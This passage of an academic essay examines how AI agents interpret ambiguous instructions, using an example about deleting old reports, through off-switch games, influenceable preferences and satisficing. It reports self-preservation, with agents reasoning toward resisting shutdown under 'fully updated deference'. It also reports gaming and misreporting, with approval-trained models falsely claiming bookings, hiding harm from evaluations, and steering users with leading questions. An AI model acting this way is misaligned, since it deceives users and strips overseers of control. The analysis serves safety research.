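If she allows the action exactly when it would not harm her, $\Delta$ is never negative. It is positive if the agent thinks that the action could be either good or bad for her. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the speaker wants the reports archived, deleting them at once is worth 4.5. Proposing to delete them is worth $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$, because she will stop the agent in the other 5% of cases. The difference is again the value of information. The agent learns from a "no" that deletion would have been a mistake, so it has a reason to let her object.

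The agent's reason to ask weakens as it becomes more certain. In an example that Neth uses to criticise the off-switch game, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so he is 90% sure she would want it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and proposing it first has an expected value of 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

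Even with a value of −100 for a mistaken deletion, the agent may still delete without asking. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that the speaker wants the reports deleted, and that it would keep them, at a value of 0, if she said "no". If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1% of the time, deleting the reports without asking has a higher expected utility than asking.

Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. If 2% of Alice's answers were misleading, Rob would lose nothing by listening to her, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. It may be reasonable for Rob to trust a well-founded belief over an unreliable answer, but his decision then depends on whether his designers gave him the right prior. The off-switch game was supposed to make the agent safe even if its designers had not described people's preferences correctly.

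Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference has limits. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also warn designers against just making a robot very uncertain, because it would be of little use. Milli and colleagues go further, finding that when people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that works out what they want does better than one that always obeys, and obeys less often as it learns. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw.

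A result from Milli and colleagues complicates the case against point estimates. They compared the optimal robot, which uses its whole belief, with one that keeps only the estimate that makes the person's orders most probable and ignores the prior. Whenever the optimal robot obeys the first order, so does the point-estimate robot, which also obeys in some cases where the optimal robot doesn't. The point-estimate robot's behaviour also doesn't change if its designers have misjudged how reliable the person is.

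The example of the old reports shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is again 99.9% sure the speaker wants the files deleted, and she names the wrong option 3% of the time. It asks, and she says "Archive." The probability that she wants archiving rises only to about 3.1%. Deleting is now worth 6.6 and archiving 6.1, so an agent that couldn't ask again would delete the files she had just told it to archive. An agent that kept only the reading that best explained her answer would archive them. Keeping every reading in the belief therefore doesn't always protect the speaker.

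*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops a different assumption, that the person knows everything the agent knows. In its File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Her assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations of system and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

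| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, her best strategy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant instead runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the other kind of code. So the best policy sometimes gives her no chance to object, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

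If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either party can share everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. This supports the grounding reply, since a shared understanding of the situation removes the reason for acting without permission. But they also show that limited communication can make the assistant defer less than it would with no communication.

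### Fully updated deference

All these results assume that the agent's beliefs and utilities have no serious errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they do. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the original form of the assistance game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the person knows which.

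In one robot out of ten, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. A faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1. Nothing the person tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down for the same reason. The result is −50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the other games can add to it.

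In the old reports example, the equivalent mistake would be to enter +100 instead of −100 for deleting files the speaker wanted to keep. The agent would then prefer deletion at every value of $p$, and it would have no reason to ask a question because no answer would change its choice. The off-switch game theorem doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct.

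Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a more general difficulty. Suppose an agent thinks that one of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, is correct, and that people know which one. While pursuing $U_1$, it sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button and concludes that $U_1$ is wrong, which leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ at 50% each.

Suppose that a compromise between the two functions would be worth 4, and that people would achieve 6 without the agent because they would pursue the correct function. If these were the only options, the agent would let people shut it down. But it could also avoid being shut down, learn which function is correct by watching people, and then pursue that function, for a value close to 10. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn later which function is correct.

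Telling the agent that it can't learn the answer doesn't help. It was willing to defer only because it believed that people's behaviour reflected the correct function, and in that case their behaviour is evidence it can learn from. Any uncertainty that it really can't resolve gets averaged out, and the agent acts as if it had a single fixed utility function:

$$\bar U = \sum_i P(i)\,U_i$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limit in their conclusion. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from what she does with the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Likewise, an agent with access to the speaker's email might read three years of her messages. If it became 99.9% sure that she wanted the reports deleted, it would delete them without asking her.

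Defenders of assistance games reply that if the true utility function is on the agent's list and the agent reasons well, it will eventually find it. Refusing to shut down would then be the right thing for people too. On this view, the danger comes from a wrong list or prior rather than from the agent's refusal to defer. That seems correct, but people want an off switch precisely because designers may make mistakes they don't know about. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Similarly, an agent that was sure the speaker meant deletion might ask her whether to empty the recycle bin as well, and follow her answer.

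Another reply relies on training. According to *The Veto Variable*, Paul Christiano has suggested that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could produce a stable willingness to accept correction. Such an agent might stop when told to without calculating that stopping was best, so the argument about full updating would not apply to it directly. It is uncertain whether current training produces such agents. In work on proxies, Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, but adds that some of it may be role-play.

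*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result works only for an agent that already aims at a person's utility, and that nobody knows how to guarantee such an aim. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts being shut down.

Sarma's complaint about the missing interrupt therefore carries over only in part. A maximising policy can include an interrupt, but the agent's reason to respect it depends on how uncertain the agent is, how reliable it thinks the speaker is, and whether its utilities are right. Carey also considered a robot with a fixed rule to shut down on command. With that rule, the person in his example gained 0.9 on average instead of making a loss, but the loss returned if the robot could avoid situations where the rule applied. An agent with such a rule would leave the reports alone when the speaker said "Stop", even if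 it was 99.9% sure that she wanted them deleted, and at that point it would not be computing a maximum.

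## When the interpreter's questions change what the speaker wants

An agent that overrides an unlikely reading, or never thinks of the right one, can harm a speaker even if her wishes never change. Conversation adds another danger, because what the agent says may change what she wants. A silent interpreter can misread "Clear out the old reports before the audit", but it can't persuade her to want something else.

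### How steering raises the score

Designers of systems that ask questions usually assume that the answer already exists. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start from a user's profile, generate questions and answers about it, remove the answers step by step, and train a model to recover the profile by asking. Bayes' rule makes the same assumption when an agent asks a question $q$ and hears an answer $o$:

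$$P(i \mid u, c, q, o) \propto P(o \mid i, q)\,P(i \mid u, c)$$

The question affects how a speaker with a given intent would answer, but it leaves the intent alone.

Suppose instead that many speakers have only a slight leaning, and that a company trains the agent on the approval they give at the end. Approval is worth 9 after deleting and 6 after archiving, perhaps because an empty folder looks more like a finished job. A neutral question, "Should I delete them or archive them?", splits speakers evenly. A leading one, "You don't need these any more, so I'll delete them, all right?", wins over 60% of those who would have chosen the archive, so that 80% of all speakers accept deletion:

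$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Neutral question:}\quad & 0.5(9) + 0.5(6) = 7.5\\
\text{Leading question:}\quad & 0.8(9) + 0.2(6) = 8.4
\end{aligned}$$

The leading question scores 0.9 more, although it doesn't help the agent learn what anyone wanted. Every speaker gets what she agreed to in both cases, so no complaint lowers the score. If $s$ is the share who accept deletion, the score is $6 + 3s$, which keeps rising until the agent has persuaded everyone to accept.

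Regret could discourage this steering if the score counted it. Suppose a speaker who finds out that she needed the reports counts as −100. Steering then raises the score only while fewer than about 2.8% of the speakers it persuades come to regret it. But a rating she gives today can't reflect what the auditors will ask for next month.

An agent like REVOIR could not plan to steer what users want, because its simulated users have intents that questions can't change. It could still steer real users by accident. If 80% of them then answered "delete", it would wrongly infer that 80% had wanted deletion before it asked, and its designers might build that figure into its prior. A policy trained on approval could learn to steer without a model of influence, since training favours whatever wording scored well.

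### Candidate answers and the preference for agreement

The 80% is invented, but conversation analysts have found reasons to expect a leading question to push answers in that direction. A question such as "You want them deleted?" contains a candidate answer, as Debbie's did when she asked Chad whether he wanted her to watch his son. According to *Offering a Candidate Answer*, people hear the candidate as the asker's best guess, and therefore as showing what the asker already knows. The candidate can also present one possibility as normal or legitimate, and people may take it as a sign of the asker's sympathies. "You'll be keeping these for the auditors, won't you?" makes keeping the reports sound responsible, whereas "You're not still holding on to these?" makes it sound like hoarding.

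In a 1973 lecture, published as *On the Preferences for Agreement and Contiguity in Sequences in Conversation* (1987), Harvey Sacks observed that people build questions that favour a particular kind of answer. Favoured answers are overwhelmingly short and immediate, while the others come late, with prefaces, softening and explanations. A speaker therefore has to do more work to turn down the agent's proposal than to accept it.

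Short answers also leave the agent's wording unchanged. Enfield, Rossano and colleagues (2018) compared how people answer yes/no questions in fourteen languages, and found that they answer with a word like "yes", or a nod, much more often than they repeat any part of the question. If the agent asks, "Shall I delete everything from before 2024?", it will probably get a bare "yes", and the only detailed description of the task will be the agent's.

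*Revisiting Preference Organization in Context* (2020) notes that studies of how quickly people answer have found results that don't fit this pattern. A quick "yes" also doesn't show what a speaker wants. She may say it because the question made agreement easy, and still want the reports archived.

### Whether the wish changes or only the answer

A company that scores a speaker's approval can't tell whether she has changed her mind or just given in. The difference matters to her, and there is some evidence that people do change their minds.

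In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better response from pairs of AI responses. Four times per person, the page where they explained their choice secretly showed the response they had rejected. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's name, "the morning star", by the brightness of Venus. When the page instead showed a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

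People easily lose track of unfamiliar text about Lucifer, and the experiment relied on deception. But Wu also reports earlier studies in which such swaps affected people's later choices between faces and how they intended to vote. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research on how choosing alters preferences and conclude that it does so most often when the preferences start out weak or uncertain. A speaker who has never thought about where old reports should go fits that description well.

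*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) provides evidence on the other side. It compared the later judgements of people questioned by a language model with those of people who had written out their preferences unaided, and found no shift. That is reassuring about ordinary questioning, but it is weaker evidence about a model that was rewarded for approval in training.

Not all influence is bad. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were pretending to buy. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after an explanation. An agent that refused to influence them would have left them unable to choose. Similarly, the agent with the old reports ought to tell the speaker that auditors often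 ask for past years' files, even though this will make her less likely to choose deletion.

Saracay and colleagues also built a shopping test in which simulated users learn their preferences from the agent. None of five leading models got more than 56% of the purchases right. Each user has a hidden target item that determines every preference she will form, so the test can count each purchase as right or wrong. An agent can help her recognise that item but can't change it. The test therefore measures how well an agent teaches users what they want, but doesn't cover cases where the teaching steers them towards wanting something else.

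### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on approval changes a model's behaviour. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small, long-superseded model that its makers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the replies rated up and away from those rated down, then collected new conversations.

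They set up four kinds of conversation in which a bad reply could please the user. Some users wanted support for harmful habits, some wanted agreement with their politics, some were wondering whether to try something risky, and some wanted the model to book a ticket using a tool that always failed. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use and theft, and falsely claiming to have booked tickets.

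Much of this was sycophancy, in which a model moves towards the user's view and tells people what they want to hear. The booking conversations also produced steering, in which the model moves the user towards an outcome that scores well. Users disliked hearing about errors, so after a failed booking the model sometimes asked whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. If a user then decided to stay at home, she no longer needed a ticket and the failed booking no longer mattered.

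In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the users seeking support rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, encouraged their habits, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference from the original model. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings, but talked users out of travelling instead.

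The simulated users were designed to give exploitable feedback, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn in training if such users exist, but not how common they are.

Companies have since trained models on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta used the heart emoji that people attach to about one in a thousand of its chatbot's messages. They trained one model to predict these "Love" reactions and used its predictions as part of the reward for training another. In a live test, the version trained with the stronger "Love" reward received 28% more hearts than the version trained without one, but it did worse on Meta's measures of helpfulness and safety. When the researchers optimised too strongly for this reward, the model began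 ending conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more public failure, an update to GPT-4o that the company released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it after a trial with a small number of users went well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

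Users may also approve of conversations that leave them less able to judge for themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of this, such as a user sending a personal message exactly as the model wrote it. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm.

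Some recent evidence suggests that feedback is not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training, using three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) may explain such mixed results. It proves that sycophancy grows when sycophantic replies are over-represented among those that receive high rewards.

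It also matters who gives the feedback. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people only slightly favoured the more agreeable reply, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. But the collections differed sharply over mistaken claims about morals or relationships. Users of Chatbot Arena, who vote on replies to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while annotators from five countries in another collection favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points. Ratings from the people an agent serves may therefore reward agreement more than ratings from outsiders do, and the agent with the old reports would learn from the people it serves.

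### A formal model of influenceable preferences

It might seem that a better objective would solve the problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, looked for one. Their model extends the decision processes used for dialogue by letting the person change along with the world. If $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind and $a_t$ is the agent's action, then

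$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of what comes next for both. Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. In an assistance game, by contrast, the intent $\theta$ never changes.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first dose at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further dose at +100. An agent that adds up his ratings as he gives them is ahead by the third dose, so it converts him. The original Bob would never want to see such material, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob would always want to see it. No policy is best by both standards, and the mathematics doesn't determine whose standard should count. If Bob were learning to enjoy exercise instead, and his ratings were the same, most people would side with the later Bob.

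Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everything she thought before |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the agent | Gives no credit for helping her to do better than that |
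| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if she develops as she would have without the agent | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays at once |
| Privileged reward | The version of her that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her she could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

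Fixing a person's initial wishes as the standard doesn't even guarantee that the agent will leave those wishes unchanged. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial wishes makes him a poet and keeps him one, which causes him to reject those wishes.

Initial reward has another weakness when an instruction is unfinished. If the speaker had no view on deleting or archiving when she spoke, her initial judgement rates them equally, and the agent may steer her towards either. Final reward has a simpler flaw, because a speaker who has come to prefer deletion gives deletion the highest rating.

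ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, does better at first. It allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then rules out any allowed policy if another allowed policy is better for some version and worse for none. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the other values are the same as before, archiving is worth 6 to a speaker who wants deletion and 10 to one who wants the archive, so it passes. Deleting is worth −100 to the second speaker, so it fails, and so does steering the speaker towards it. But the test also forbids deletion when the speaker plainly asks for it, if the agent could have turned her into someone who wanted the reports kept.

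The test also requires a definition of doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to give in practice. It is especially hard for an interpreter, because even a question like "Should I delete them or archive them?" suggests two options to the speaker and leaves out a third, moving them.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging how preferences change over time instead of how well an agent satisfies them. The changes should be coherent, grounded in evidence and free of manipulation, among other things, and the person should endorse them on reflection. These conditions are sensible, but somebody still has to decide which influences count as manipulation.

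### The dilemma for the strong thesis

Suppose a speaker leaned towards the archive but accepted deletion because of the leading question. On the strong thesis, she meant whatever the two parties settled on, so she meant deletion, and the agent that deletes her files has understood her correctly. If she had heard the neutral question and chosen the archive, she would have meant that instead. The thesis therefore leaves no fact about her meaning that could make the steered acceptance wrong, and it implies that an agent able to persuade every speaker would never misinterpret anyone.

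A defender could say that the agent overrode her earlier leaning. But then whether the agent interpreted her correctly depends partly on something she had in mind before the exchange. That is the weak thesis, or close to it, and it restores the argmax's target.

The defender could appeal to her interests instead, since she may still need the reports for the audit. This explains what is wrong in the worst cases, but not what is wrong with steering her toward one of two archives that would serve her equally well, merely because it earns the agent a higher rating. Many people would still say the choice should have been hers.

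The middle thesis has a smaller version of the same problem. It gives grounds to object when an agent overrides the part of an intention that was already definite, but where the intention was open, there was nothing to override. Carassa and Colombetti can say that Evelyn steered Barry from dinner to the project draft, because he had meant dinner. They couldn't say this if he had had no plan in mind when he asked whether she was free.

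### Whether the speaker could have refused

The most promising reply is that the speaker's acceptance of an interpretation settles what she meant only if she could have refused it or reopened the matter, much as a signature binds only someone who was free not to sign. This condition doesn't appeal to an earlier intention, so a defender of the strong thesis can accept it.

The condition gives the right result in some cases. If the agent deletes the reports as soon as she says "Fine", she can't reopen the matter, so her acceptance settles less than it seemed to. People also need to know what they could refuse, and the users in the booking experiment couldn't object to the agent hiding the tool's failure because they couldn't see that it had failed.

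The leading question is a harder case. Every speaker who heard it could have said, "No, archive them," and 20% did choose the archive. If being able to refuse is enough to meet the condition, the other 80% have settled on deletion, and the condition has changed nothing.

An experiment by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, suggests that possibility may be worth little. They gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements that stayed on the screen. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three answers, two of which broke a listed requirement. All participants could ask for changes and were told to check the answers against the list.

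People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They also spent less time reading, averaging 55 seconds rather than 81. The effect was strongest where the assistant had asked about the part of the task it got wrong. In one case it asked whether the participant would install the lock personally, respected the answer, and then recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, though the deadline was one week away. Participants accepted 60% of answers with a fault of this kind, but 43% when the fault lay in a part the assistant hadn't asked about.

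Some extra trust was reasonable, since the answers that followed questions did fit people's preferences better, and nobody stood to lose a real lock. But each question offered two options and gave an advantage and a drawback of both, so the questions weren't leading. Fair questions can still make people less likely to refuse, even when they plainly have the power to.

The defender could require that refusing be about as easy as accepting, not merely possible. The leading question would then fail, because its wording alone changed the answers of 30 speakers in every 100. But applying this test means comparing their answers with what they would have said to a fairer question. Meaning then becomes what the parties would have settled on under fair conditions, rather than what they actually settled on. An agent can estimate that hypothetical agreement by ranking the possibilities and picking the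 most probable.

The right to reopen is also least useful when steering has changed what the speaker wants. A speaker who only gave in may come back the next day and ask for the archive, but one who has come to want the reports gone has no reason to, just as the converted Bob has no reason to complain.

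## Dialogue policies that do not maximise

A dialogue policy that maximises approval favours leading questions, and one that maximises expected utility acts without checking readings too unlikely to justify a question. An interpreter might avoid both faults by settling for a good enough move, imitating the better moves that careful people make, respecting the speaker's rights regardless of what it expects to gain by violating them, or handing hard choices back to her.

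Two versions of the instruction "Clear out the old reports before the audit" can test these proposals. In the first, the probabilities that the speaker wants the reports deleted, archived or moved are the usual 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If asking a question lowers utility by 1, asking is worth 9, archiving 7.0, moving 5.65 and deleting −50.5. In the second, the agent is 99.5% sure that the speaker wants the reports deleted and assigns the remaining 0.5% to archiving. Deleting is now worth 9.45, asking 9 and archiving 6.02, so a maximiser deletes the reports, although about five speakers in a thousand wanted to keep them.

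### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an outcome that is good enough. It is an old Northumbrian word for satisfying, according to Mallard's *Approaches of non-optimization* (2023). A satisficing agent has an aspiration level and takes the first option it finds that reaches that level.

With an aspiration level of 5, the agent passes the first test, because it will ask, archive or move the reports, whichever it considers first. It can fail the second test, where deleting also scores above 5. Raising the level to 9.2 makes this worse, because only deletion then scores high enough.

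The grounding criterion suggests a better standard, since it concerns whether the parties have understood each other well enough, not how good the outcome is likely to be. The agent could refuse to delete anything unless the chance of a misunderstanding is below 0.1%, in which case it would ask in the second test. The drawback is that it would have to ask whenever the doubtful reading has a probability between 0.1% and 0.9%, where a maximiser would have gone ahead.

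Somebody still has to choose the figure of one in a thousand. Horvitz and Paek (2000), in *Grounding Criterion*, derive such figures from decision theory, which they say gives "an explicit method for determining the grounding criterion". Paek and Horvitz (1999), in *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, show how this works in their automated receptionist. If the probability of the visitor's most likely goal is above a threshold set by cost-benefit analysis, the system proceeds. Below that threshold, it either asks the visitor to confirm the goal or gathers more information, but it doesn't ask for confirmation if the probability is also below a second, lower threshold.

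Applied to the old reports, this analysis gives the same threshold that a maximiser uses, $1 - c/110$, or about 99.1% when a question costs 1. The agent therefore deletes the reports in the second test, and here the objection that satisficing is maximisation under another name is correct. The receptionist also adjusts its costs during the conversation, using records such as how many questions it has asked. Earlier questions could therefore make such an agent more likely to delete without asking, although the files would be no easier to recover.

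The objection does not hold for satisficing in general. Salant and Spenkuch (2026) built a model of satisficing in which people misjudge complex options more often than simple ones. Some of its predictions contradict those of maximisation models. They found that hundreds of millions of moves by experienced chess players fitted the satisficing model, and they rejected maximisation. Satisficing and maximising are therefore different ways of choosing, at least when the threshold isn't set by calculating the maximum.

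In language models, satisficing has so far meant something closer to a compromise. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) starts from the idea that once a reply is harmless enough, people don't care about making it more so. Its method sets a minimum for secondary objectives such as harmlessness instead of maximising every objective. It proposes estimating the minimum from GPT-4's judgements of which replies are better, and refining it with human feedback. But the level that satisfies most people is a poor guide to what the five speakers in a thousand need.

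A satisficer also has no reason to avoid a high score. In *On aspiration-based designs*, the SatisfIA project starts from this point and gives agents goals in the form of constraints. One of its designs, in *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, tries to make the expected total equal a set value, so exceeding that value is no better than falling short of it. This would help with steering. In the earlier example, the neutral question earned an approval score of 7.5 and the leading question 8.4. A satisficer with a level of 7.5 could use either question, but an agent aiming at exactly 7.5 would have a reason to use the neutral one.

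It helps less with the unlikely reading. An agent aiming for a value of exactly 8 in the second test could reach it by deleting the reports 58% of the time and archiving them otherwise. The agent would need another rule to prefer a mixture of asking and archiving, which can reach the same value without destroying anything the speaker wanted.

### Sampling from what careful people do

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation as a more exact form of satisficing. The method needs a trusted distribution, $\gamma$, such as the moves that careful office clerks would make and how often they would make them. The agent ranks these moves by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution and picks at random from that part. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that it makes move $a$, then

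$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

No move can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was among the clerks. It follows that for any harm $h(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a)$$

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent that chooses from the top 10% of options causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as one that follows the trusted distribution, and an agent that chooses from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. The method's main attraction is that the agent doesn't have to know what the harm is, so the limit also covers values that the designers left out of the score.

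Suppose that in the second test 10% of clerks would delete the reports, 60% would ask and 30% would archive them:

| Move | Expected utility | Clerks | Top half ($q = 0.5$) | Top tenth ($q = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 9.45 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Ask | 9 | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Archive | 6.02 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistaken deletions per 1,000 instructions | | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

Choosing from the top half reduces mistaken deletions from five to one and lowers expected utility only from 9.45 to 9.09. Choosing from the top tenth gives the same result as maximising. The protection comes from the clerks, and lowering $q$ far enough removes it.

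In the first test, hardly any clerk would delete the reports. If 2% would, an agent choosing from the top half deletes them at most 4% of the time, even with the +100 error in its utilities that makes a maximiser delete them every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Let $U$ be the score the agent can see and $k$ the average loss, missing from that score, that the demonstrators' own behaviour causes. If the missing part can only make things worse, then

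$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{true value}] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

If what the score leaves out can also be a large benefit, the guarantee no longer holds, because good and bad effects may cancel out among the demonstrators while the agent keeps only the bad ones. Conversation has such unscored benefits. For example, a clerk's open question may lead the speaker to mention the superseded drafts, and no score for the agent's three readings would include that benefit.

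Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to stay up and travel. Quantilisers did better than agents that maximised the score in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in the hopping task, at $q = 0.01$, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. So a designer with good demonstrations may gain little by ranking them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* also questions whether quantilising adds much to a generative model that people already trust.

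It is also unclear which model deserves that trust in a dialogue. If the trusted distribution comes from a chat assistant that rarely asks for clarification, the top half of its moves will contain few questions.

Long conversations weaken the bound. An agent that picks from the top half at each of ten turns can make a particular sequence of moves up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as it was among the clerks. Ten individually ordinary remarks could together steer the speaker towards deletion. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying $q$ once to whole policies would restore the bound, but policies are much harder to sample and rank than single moves.

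Engineers already use a close relative of the method, best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts $N$ candidates and a second model picks one. This selection makes no candidate more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the first model alone. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), the second model picks an agent's action at every turn and is told to choose the one that makes the most progress. This reduced rare failures, such as malformed tool calls and endless loops, but it also favoured actions that carried out the task over actions that inspected something. An interpreter built this way might well delete the reports instead of opening them first. As $N$ grows, the selected replies also drift away from the model's typical ones, which can make them worse by the true standard. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses this by subtracting a penalty from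 the scores of replies that the scoring model can't judge reliably.

A designer can't simply tell a language model to quantilise, either. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can't reliably choose at random with stated probabilities. In one task, a model decides which of four servers to inspect, and an attacker targets the one it inspects least. Inspecting them equally often would hold the attacker to a 75% success rate, but the models' choices let the attacker succeed 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. An ordinary program outside the model would have to make the random draw.

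Quantilisation is strictly a form of constrained maximisation, because it has the highest expected utility of all the ways to choose that keep every possible harm within $1/q$ times its level under $\gamma$. But the critique of maximisation has little force against it, since this bound holds even if the probabilities and utilities used in quantilisation are wrong, whereas an ordinary maximiser protects the speaker only as far as those estimates are right.

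### The speaker's right to reopen

These methods give the speaker no standing of her own, since she matters only because the agent has estimated her wishes or because clerks would have treated her well. In *Communication as commitment sharing* (2019), the philosopher and linguist Bart Geurts instead treats communication as sharing commitments rather than conveying intentions, and holds that people use these commitments to coordinate what they do. In a later talk, he gives the example of promising to mow the lawn, which commits the speaker to mowing it. Other statuses, such as permissions, work similarly.

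Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, replies to Geurts by defending the older view that a speech act depends on the speaker's communicative intention. An engineer doesn't have to take sides, because an agent can keep track of permissions whichever account of meaning is correct.

The account gives the agent two design rules. The agent may act on an interpretation only within the permission the speaker has given, and the speaker may withdraw or reopen that permission at any time, regardless of what the agent expects to lose. Chen and colleagues' ledger of accepted proposals is an early version of the first rule.

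The second rule must treat the speaker and the agent differently. *Nevermind* (2024) analyses retraction as a proposal to return the common ground to an earlier state, which the other party can reject. That is reasonable between equals. If Barbara has turned down other plans to go for a walk with Albert, she can object when he takes back the invitation. But if an agent could reject "No, keep them", the speaker would have little control over it. Her withdrawal must therefore take effect at once, while the agent must get her agreement before dropping something it has promised.

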